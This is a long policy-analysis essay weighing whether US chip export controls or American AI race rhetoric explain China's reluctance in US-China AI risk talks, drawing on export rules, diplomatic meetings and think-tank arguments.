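# Chip export controls or threat rhetoric: what explains China's reluctance in AI risk talks

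## The chip rules, the talks and the question of cause

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them through a series of export rules known as the chip controls. The two governments have also begun to discuss the risks of AI, such as accidents, military use and systems that slip out of human control. At their first official meeting on these risks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side raised the chip controls.

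Observers disagree about why China has been guarded in these talks. Some point to the chip controls, others to the way Americans talk about AI. American researchers, company heads and officials often describe AI as a contest that one of the two countries will win (race framing) and China's progress as a danger that the United States must outpace (the threat narrative). Other observers doubt that either the controls or the rhetoric made much difference.

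### Why chips matter

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running examples through it and adjusting the weights slightly each time, which takes an enormous number of simple multiplications. An ordinary processor does a few of these at a time, while the chips used for most AI work do thousands at once. "Compute" usually means the computing power a developer has for training a model and running it for users.

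Large models need thousands of chips working together, so performance depends on how fast the chips pass data to one another (the interconnect speed) as well as on the speed of each chip. It also depends on memory, because a fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives a speed of about 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory and about 3,350 gigabytes a second for high-bandwidth memory, which stacks its layers close to the processor.

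Washington had leverage because the supply of such chips was concentrated. Few companies can make them or the equipment used to produce them, and nearly all of those companies are in the United States or its close partners, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In 2022 the American designer Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Nvidia kept its position partly through software, because programmers had built their work around its tools and customers who switched had to rebuild that work.

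### The rule of 7 October 2022

For about four years before that date, the US had restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, beginning with the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei. It then targeted China as a whole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports.

Under the rule, a seller needed a licence to send China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The interconnect condition excluded chips for single machines, such as games consoles, but not those that data centres link in large numbers. BIS would judge most applications under a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement effectively a ban. CSIS pointed out that the ban covered every buyer in China, even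 an American company with a data centre there. It also applied to chips from third countries if their makers relied on American technology.

The rule also limited China's ability to make its own advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence to supply factories in China that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are newer), and similar limits applied to memory chip factories (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The bureau would refuse licences by default for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. Americans needed a licence even to help such factories with their work. The rule restricted parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking machines. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology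 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022) that the rule largely deprived China of the computing power to train AI at scale. He had earlier warned that such a broad ban might push Chinese firms to build a supply chain beyond American reach.

BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and watch its citizens, and that the rule would limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for purposes contrary to American interests. These reasons concern particular uses of AI, but the rule covers civilian and military buyers alike, so a Chinese firm that wants chips for a translation service faces the same ban as a weapons laboratory. BIS argued that "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of tying commercial research to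 the armed forces, made it hard to tell civilian purchases from military ones. Earlier experience supported this argument. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university still built new supercomputers with them because shell companies could buy what it could not. An American official who calls the rule a military measure and a Chinese official who calls it a blow to the country's whole AI industry are both describing it accurately.

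### What the later rules added

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with the interconnect slowed to below the limit. On 17 October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by dropping the interconnect condition and adding a test of performance density, meaning performance relative to chip size (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and to exports to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, to keep chips from reaching China indirectly.

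Rhodium Group's *All In* supplies the figures for the density test. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gives 4,800. A data-centre chip falls under the presumption of denial if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density, TPP per square millimetre, is at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04, so its TPP is about 4,990. If a designer cut it into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 2,500 but still a density of 6.04, so both would fall under the presumption of denial.

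On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods. Memory was a weak point for China because, according to CSIS, Huawei's best AI processor still depended on high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean firm Samsung. BIS also stated its purpose more openly than before, saying that one of its two main objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI "that has the potential to change the future of warfare".

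The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 applied well beyond China. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have required a licence for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes three tiers of countries: close allies could buy freely, most of the world faced a cap, and China remained in the most restricted group. The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the framework, and told enforcement staff to ignore it. The 2022 to 2024 controls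 on China stayed in place.

The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a rule that tightened the controls again. Until then the controls had covered shipments of chips, and a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in a data centre abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 2,400 A100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips might pass through them to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

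### The official contacts

Over the same period the two governments took up AI risk at six official meetings:

- Woodside, California: November 2023
- Geneva: May 2024
- Lima: November 2024
- Beijing: May 2026
- Washington: September 2026
- Shenzhen: November 2026

Officials met in Geneva to discuss only AI. The other five meetings were between the US and Chinese presidents, who discussed AI among other subjects. The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The new data-centre rule took effect the same day.

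### What "reluctance" can mean

Beijing's reluctance in these talks could mean that it declined to meet, or that Chinese officials met but declined to discuss the risks the Americans raised. It could also mean that they discussed those risks willingly but declined to make commitments, whether in a joint statement or as a limit on what China's armed forces and companies may do.

Cancelling a meeting, changing the subject and refusing to make commitments may each have a different cause. Governments often call off meetings in protest at something recent, and a new export rule is an obvious candidate. When the Chinese delegation in Geneva turned the conversation to the chip restrictions, it may have cared about chips above all, or it may have had little it wanted to say about the risks on the American list. A refusal to make commitments has more possible causes. A country with less compute than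 its rival may think any agreed limit would keep it in second place, and a country that dislikes foreign inspection would refuse limits whatever the state of the chip trade.

Commitments are also the hardest of the three to interpret. An agreement takes two parties, so the lack of one does not show which of them held back. A friendly statement is also not always a commitment. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but that is not an agreement to do, or to stop doing, anything in particular.

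How reluctant China ever was to meet is disputed. It took part in all six meetings. The Woodside meeting came a month after the Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023, and the Geneva meeting came six months after Woodside. Any argument that China stalled has to rely on the gaps between meetings, above all the eighteen months between Lima and Beijing, during which the US presidency changed hands.

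### Three explanations

If the chip controls explain China's reluctance, Beijing held back because Washington was withholding the hardware that China's AI industry depended on, and Beijing would not treat AI safety as a separate matter while that continued. If the rhetoric explains it, talk of a race against a dangerous rival persuaded Beijing that American safety proposals were meant to keep China behind. If neither explains it, Beijing would have behaved in much the same way without the controls or the rhetoric, for reasons of its own such as distrust of American intentions or a wish to catch up before accepting limits.

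The controls and the rhetoric may also have acted together. In September 2022, weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The rule's preamble cites China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 as one of the reasons for restricting its access to chips, so the same document contained both the threat narrative and the restriction. If American officials wrote the rules because they already saw AI as a race, Chinese complaints about chips are partly complaints about that view.

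## The case that the chip controls set Beijing's stance

Those who blame the chip controls for Beijing's caution argue that the controls affect AI talks more directly than an arms embargo would. A government under an arms embargo can still discuss matters other than weapons with the country that imposed it, but the chip controls restrict the computing power on which all advanced AI depends. On this view, Chinese leaders may worry about dangerous AI as much as anyone, but they distrust a government that proposes to discuss limits on AI after already imposing limits on China.

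### From a chip rule to distrust of safety proposals

The controls restrict China more over time even if nobody amends them. Under the 2022 rule, China could not buy chips above a fixed level of performance, while buyers elsewhere could keep buying better ones. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a Chinese developer limited to chips at the ceiling would have half the performance per chip of the best available after two years and an eighth after six. Gregory Allen, who directed AI governance work at CSIS, wrote in October 2022 that the Biden administration intended to hold the ceiling constant so that the gap would grow.

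If American negotiators then proposed that developers in both countries run safety tests before training any model above a certain amount of compute, the requirement would bind American firms first, because they have more chips. Beijing could still distrust it, because a pause at that threshold would preserve the American lead and someone would have to check that both sides complied. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could gather detailed information about the hardware and its vulnerabilities. In a Chinese data centre, that might include which restricted chips had reached China and how well the domestic ones worked. American officials could use this information to write the next export rule.

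Beijing can lose ground even in a talk without proposals. If Chinese officials agree to discuss safety and leave chips aside, Washington gets the conversation it wanted and keeps its restrictions, which begin to look settled. Linkage, which makes progress on one subject depend on concessions on another, avoids this. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander instead recommend keeping export controls out of the talks so that they remain a modest exchange of technical practice. This would keep the talks from becoming a trade negotiation, but it would also ask the Chinese side to set aside its main complaint before they begin.

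In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it treats China's AI development as a strategic threat and expands sanctions and export controls. Xiao advises against new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. A paper from the center makes the more general point that when trust is low, each side can take even a well-meant proposal for a competitive move.

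Both texts include causes other than chips. Xiao wants less talk of rivalry, and according to the centre's paper, the "AI race" narrative makes the distrust worse. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks. Xiao has no stated role in the negotiations, and a Chinese scholar who wants the restrictions eased has a reason to present them as the obstacle. Even so, the advice about timing is specific, and it implies that a new restriction can damage a particular meeting.

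The two governments' conduct also fits this argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Chinese delegation in Geneva as foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that for most of a year under the second Trump administration, AI negotiations between the two countries centred on chip controls and compute restrictions. Over the same period, think tanks, experts and companies kept talking to one another. If China were reluctant because it disliked the subject, those contacts would probably have dried up too. However, the same account describes the White House as fairly cold towards reviving the safety dialogue, so Beijing was not the only government focused on other issues.

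### How people read the rules in autumn 2022

Chinese officials had good reason to see the first rule as an attack on their AI industry, because well-informed Americans immediately described it that way. Allen, who approved of the policy, called it "strangling with an intent to kill" and paraphrased Washington's message to China about the future of AI as "We and our allies are going there. You can't come." He explained that the United States had previously tried to keep its own chip technology two generations ahead of China's, and was now trying to push China's below the level it had already reached. For example, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had just begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips at one factory, and the rule cut that factory off even from older American equipment. Allen took this to be an attempt to shut down the production line.

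Allen ended with a list of problems that policymakers still had to solve: smuggling through foreign subsidiaries, the slow pace of blacklisting, China's position in older chips, American research funding that might help China, allied support and the enforcement agency's budget. The list did not include the controls' effect on any future talks about AI risk. Allen wrote it a month before ChatGPT came out, when few people in Washington were planning such talks.

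Sheehan was less enthusiastic but read the purpose in much the same way. He called the rule the largest American move so far to undermine Chinese technology and described the policy as a "strongly zero-sum approach". In his account, if Washington kept selling chips, China would stay dependent and the United States could threaten to cut off sales later. Stopping would do more damage now but risk the independent supply chain he had warned of, since Chinese chip designers, factories and toolmakers would have to work with one another. The administration bet that it could damage China's industry so badly that the lost leverage would not matter.

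That leverage also mattered to people who worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and they disagreed about the rule within days. Some welcomed a delay to Chinese developers because they thought the leading Western laboratories at least took the danger seriously. Others replied that a China with its own chip industry would have no reason to accept safety standards in return for American hardware. Some also worried that the rule would convince Beijing it was in an arms race and lead it to spend more on AI, and some asked whether the rule would also damage cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

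Part of this disagreement was about whether anyone important in China cared about AI risk. People who thought nobody did expected that angering Beijing would do little harm to cooperation. Their view was understandable, since such concern was not yet prominent, but they were wrong about the scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directed a major Chinese AI laboratory and had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI systems that improve themselves. He and his colleagues argued that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures, as Sheehan (2024) reports in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

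### Triolo's argument

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argued against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in *The Cairo Review* in 2025. He criticises compute governance, the idea of steering AI development by controlling who can obtain large amounts of compute. He writes that its early supporters wanted to keep dangerous AI away from anyone who might misuse it, and that they came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. He thinks this was a serious mistake, because any worldwide safety rules need the agreement of the Chinese government and Chinese companies, which lead the field together with their American counterparts. In his view, American policy "has blocked" progress towards such rules and will continue to do so.

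The change of target matters because compute governance was a safety measure before it was a measure against China. If Washington had restricted chips purely to protect a trade advantage, Beijing could have complained about trade and discussed safety separately. That separation is much harder to keep up when people justify the restriction as a way to prevent dangerous AI, because a Chinese official who accepts that reasoning has accepted a justification for the restriction.

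Triolo expects the damage to grow as both countries approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do. Neither government would want to slow down if it believed the other might get there first. Without dialogue, each would have to guess at the other's progress, and he warns that a wrong guess could lead to an attack on data centres or to Chinese action against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

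Much of Triolo's evidence comes from the international meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Over the next eighteen months, several governments set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and linked them in a network. Triolo feared that the Trump administration's attention to export controls would derail this work. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he sat in on a closed meeting where China presented its own network of AI safety organisations. In Singapore that spring, Chinese academics and safety researchers joined a meeting on research priorities with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the institutes. No leading Chinese AI company attended, and Triolo called the Chinese government's position unclear. He added that Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, making it harder for them to take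 part in international conferences.

The blacklisting is the most direct of these examples, because it connects an American restriction to a Chinese organisation's difficulty in attending. The other evidence gives weaker support for the word "blocked". China created its safety network and Chinese researchers came to Singapore while the controls were in force. Triolo's strongest claims about the institutes are also predictions about what further American measures might do. Some of the exclusion had nothing to do with Beijing's willingness, since, according to Geopolitechs, the United States did not invite China to the institute network meeting it hosted in San Francisco.

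Triolo, who makes one of the fuller arguments against the chip controls, does not treat them as a purely material cause either. Much of his essay discusses the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow lasting dominance over all rivals. In a later post, which Domino Theory quotes, he also objected to rhetoric, warning that publicly presenting Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit extraction would make technical safety dialogue "harder, not easier".

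He nevertheless suggests that Washington relax some controls, such as those on chips for running finished models, to build confidence for talks on AGI. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further in the same Domino Theory article. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. This bargain makes most sense if the controls are what holds Beijing back. If Chinese leaders would refuse limits on their AI for other reasons, the United States would loosen its controls and get little in return.

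### How much the lack of chips hurts

How strongly Beijing resents the chip controls depends partly on how much they harm China. In 2022 Sheehan expected them to have a devastating effect on China's access to advanced chips for one to three years, and thought alternative supplies of some chipmaking tools and parts would likely appear after four to ten years. Chinese officials therefore prepared for the first AI talks, in 2023 and 2024, during the years when he expected the most harm.

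Chinese developers still produced strong models. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released V3 in late 2024 and R1 in early 2025, and Americans drew opposite lessons from them. In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a forum that DeepSeek's abilities had been exaggerated, but that with unlimited compute the company "might become a closer competitor". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, so Clark had reasons to present the chip shortage as real and useful.

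Triolo, who reports Clark's remark, opposes the controls and has reasons to play down the shortage. He wrote in 2025 that both countries had enough compute for at least the next two generations of models. He also cited Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as a supporter of the controls who had come to think they sped up Chinese progress. Yet Triolo accepted that the controls would make it harder for Chinese firms to obtain advanced compute in large quantities until domestic supply grew. He also wrote that the pressure had spread from building models to using them. In April 2025 Washington banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules and that developers need mainly to run finished models.

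By September 2026, the gap between Chinese and American AI looked small to many Americans. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the best American systems. Such results show that the controls did not keep Chinese firms out of advanced AI, but leave open how much further those firms would have got with more chips, or how many customers they could have served.

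Beijing's resentment does not depend on the exact size of the chip shortfall. A government can take offence at an attempt to hold it back even when the attempt partly fails, and in 2022 Beijing had to act on forecasts. But if the harm from the controls caused its reluctance, Beijing should become easier to deal with as Chinese firms find other chips.

### A sincere complaint may still not be the cause

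Chinese officials may be sincere in their complaints about chips and still have other reasons for avoiding commitments. Raising the controls at a safety meeting carries little risk, might win a concession, and puts the blame for a poor result on Washington. An official who opposed any limit on Chinese AI would therefore make the same complaint as one who was willing to discuss safety once China got the chips. Their behavior would differ only after a real concession, when the official willing to discuss safety would do so and the other would raise a new objection.

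China's interest in AI safety also grew in the two years after the first controls, according to Sheehan. In October 2023, the month BIS tightened the controls, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. A few weeks later China sent a vice minister to the Bletchley Park summit and, like the United States, signed its declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In a major policy document in July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan warns against reading too much into the Bletchley signature, since Beijing also feared being left out of international rule-making. That fear is a weaker explanation for the party document, which set domestic policy.

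Other domestic documents support the same conclusion. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese texts collected in April 2024, from government rules to company papers on new models. They sorted passages by the risk discussed, judged how closely the two countries agreed, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They deliberately left out international declarations, so the overlap does not come from diplomats signing the same text. However, it comes partly from company papers, which need not reflect state policy, and the researchers relied on their own judgement without formally measuring how consistently they coded the passages.

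The controls clearly did not stop China from taking AI risk seriously or from signing general statements about it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of catastrophic AI risk, finds that Beijing has expressed willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. It quotes Xi warning about loss of control in 2026, after four years of chip restrictions. The controls more plausibly explain why Beijing was guarded with Washington in particular, but China's record elsewhere does not quite fit even that explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which South Korea hosted, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the pledge for companies.

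### Scientists kept working together

The chip rules leave scientists free to write papers together, and American and Chinese researchers do so often. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, more than for any other pair of countries, based on data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the American-Chinese share of international collaboration across five subfields of AI at about 12.4 percent, also the largest of any pair.

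Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has kept that position. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author at all. Their yearly comparison leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it includes less than three months under the October 2022 rule. It shows that the two countries' safety researchers worked together before the controls, but it provides very little evidence of what happened afterwards.

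Evidence from later years covers AI research in general. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* examined the papers at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, and in 2025, 141 of 5,290 did. The share fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 percent. Both years came after the first controls, so the comparison cannot show whether there was more joint work before the controls.

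Safety is also a small part of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related papers from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI papers. About 30 percent of the safety papers had American authors and 12 percent had Chinese authors, though the count leaves out work published only in Chinese. The American-Chinese partnership is less prominent in the related field of bias in AI systems. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that American researchers wrote 13 papers with Chinese researchers, compared with 29 with British, 17 with Canadian and 14 with German researchers.

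Joint papers are limited evidence of how the controls affected Beijing, because professors can work together without their governments trusting each other and without promising anything on a state's behalf. But the papers do weaken the broader claim that the controls made cooperation on AI safety impossible, as do the continuing meetings between experts. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

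Restrictions can still affect scientists indirectly. Bucknall and colleagues note that national guidance may ask academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the list of export-controlled goods. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer opportunities to deal with each other directly, and wants them to be able to meet without fearing trouble with later travel. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds that the two countries' researchers are collaborating less across 74 technologies.

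But the drift began before the October 2022 rule. ETO cites a Japanese government analysis that found joint American-Chinese research across all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, while international collaboration in general rose by 7 percent. Joint research in AI did not fall.

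## The case that threat rhetoric set Beijing's stance

Americans began to describe AI as a race with China about five years before Washington restricted chip exports to the country. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a sponsored article for *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

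Two Cambridge researchers soon warned that this kind of talk could itself do damage. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. They acknowledged that the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and governments such as China's had announced that they wanted to lead. The paper shared the best paper award at the 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, so the warning reached other researchers early.

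Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were writing about AI development in general, years before the two governments held any talks on AI risk. Using their warning to explain Beijing's caution in those talks requires an account of how American rhetoric would change what Chinese officials do. Chinese leaders may take the rhetoric as a statement of what the United States intends. It may weaken people in China who argue for safety rules, because their opponents can point to a rival that has promised not to slow down. Or it may persuade American officials to adopt the chip controls that Beijing then objects to.

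### Who calls it a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in May 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

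This claim is compatible with ordinary rivalry. China wants to lead in AI, but Transformer found little sign that its government expects one breakthrough to decide who leads. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led push towards AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Beijing prioritises long-term development.

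However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were racing to superintelligence.

Critics of the race story disagree about which Americans are most responsible for it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, blames industry. It finds that since the mid-2010s companies and their allies have used the story mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. A similar fight took place in California's legislature in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. A campaign site paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz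 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, put more weight on officials and policy commentators, who regard AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

A lobbyist's warning is easier for Beijing to discount than a minister's. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, and Chinese analysts could presumably have reached the same conclusion.

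The statements in the table show that many kinds of speaker have used the language of rivalry. Transformer, Rendall and colleagues, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) report these statements.

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, a federal body | China's progress should concern all Americans, and Washington should tighten controls on chipmaking equipment |
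| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | The United States must beat China to superintelligence |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Allied countries should build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress | Congress should fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI |
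| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor | "America Must Win the AI War" |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, in comments to the government | The Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030 |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration | The United States is in a race for global dominance in AI |

Of these, only the statements by Zuckerberg and the security commission came before the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Race talk was already common by then, and Transformer reports that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage had become popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the texts critics cite most often had not yet appeared.

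These critics are also fewer than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning, wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and co-wrote the academic paper that the Transformer article draws on. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work to describe who promotes the narrative. The group has since grown. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), for example, collects essays against the arms-race framing, though the school is also part of Cambridge.

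### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the month after the Geneva talks. He expected AI to decide which countries held power, thought China's leaders would come to see the importance of AGI, and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on compute and energy to win.

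The part of his argument most relevant to AI talks is his claim that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage, if necessary, to make its systems safe. For example, it could spend extra time on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. He thought the lead would also let Washington oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack while the United States was pulling ahead, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

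In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND, an American policy research institute. Allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. According to Transformer's summary, the allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share in AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

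Both men assumed that a lead in AI could last long enough to use. Abiri doubts this, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A short-lived lead would not let Washington dictate safety rules, but Beijing might still object to its trying.

Neither man held public office, and each had a commercial interest in the subject. Soon after his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, reportedly now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers. They may well have believed what they wrote, but a reader in Beijing would have reason to ask whether they spoke for the American government or for their own businesses.

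Both essays came out after the Geneva talks, so Chinese diplomats there could not have been reacting to them. If the essays influenced Beijing, it was from the Lima meeting of November 2024 onwards.

### Taking the words as American intentions

A Chinese official who read the essays as a guide to American policy would have good reason to distrust safety talks. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win first and then oversee the safety rules, so a proposal to discuss safety before the race was over might look like an attempt to set those rules early. Easing the chip controls would not remove this suspicion. Amodei's terms, as Transformer summarises them, required authoritarian countries to change their political systems, and the Communist Party could hardly accept that in return for chips or anything else.

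Officials have used language similar to that in the essays. In January 2025 reporters from the news site Axios wrote that President Biden's senior staff had calculated every move on AI "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". At the Paris summit the next month, where China was also represented, Vice President JD Vance said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI to strengthen their military". Vance did not name China in the passage that Abiri quotes, but most listeners would have understood that he meant it. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project only advises Congress, and The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the politics of AI, called the evidence behind the call "threadbare". A foreign ministry might still take the call as a sign of where Congress was heading.

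In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States "set the global standard". This supports the suspicion that Washington sees safety rules as a contest to win. Yet in about the same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official AI discussions led by Bessent, so his words evidently did not rule out planning for talks.

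If Chinese leaders had fully accepted the premises of the race, they should have done more than hold back in meetings. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, partly because they raise the risk of war between great powers. A government that believed both and saw its rival ahead would have strong reasons to do almost anything to catch up, or to sabotage the rival's programme. China's failure to centralise its compute is not what one would expect from such a government. Perhaps its leaders thought American talk of AGI was exaggerated, or lacked the chips for a state-led programme.

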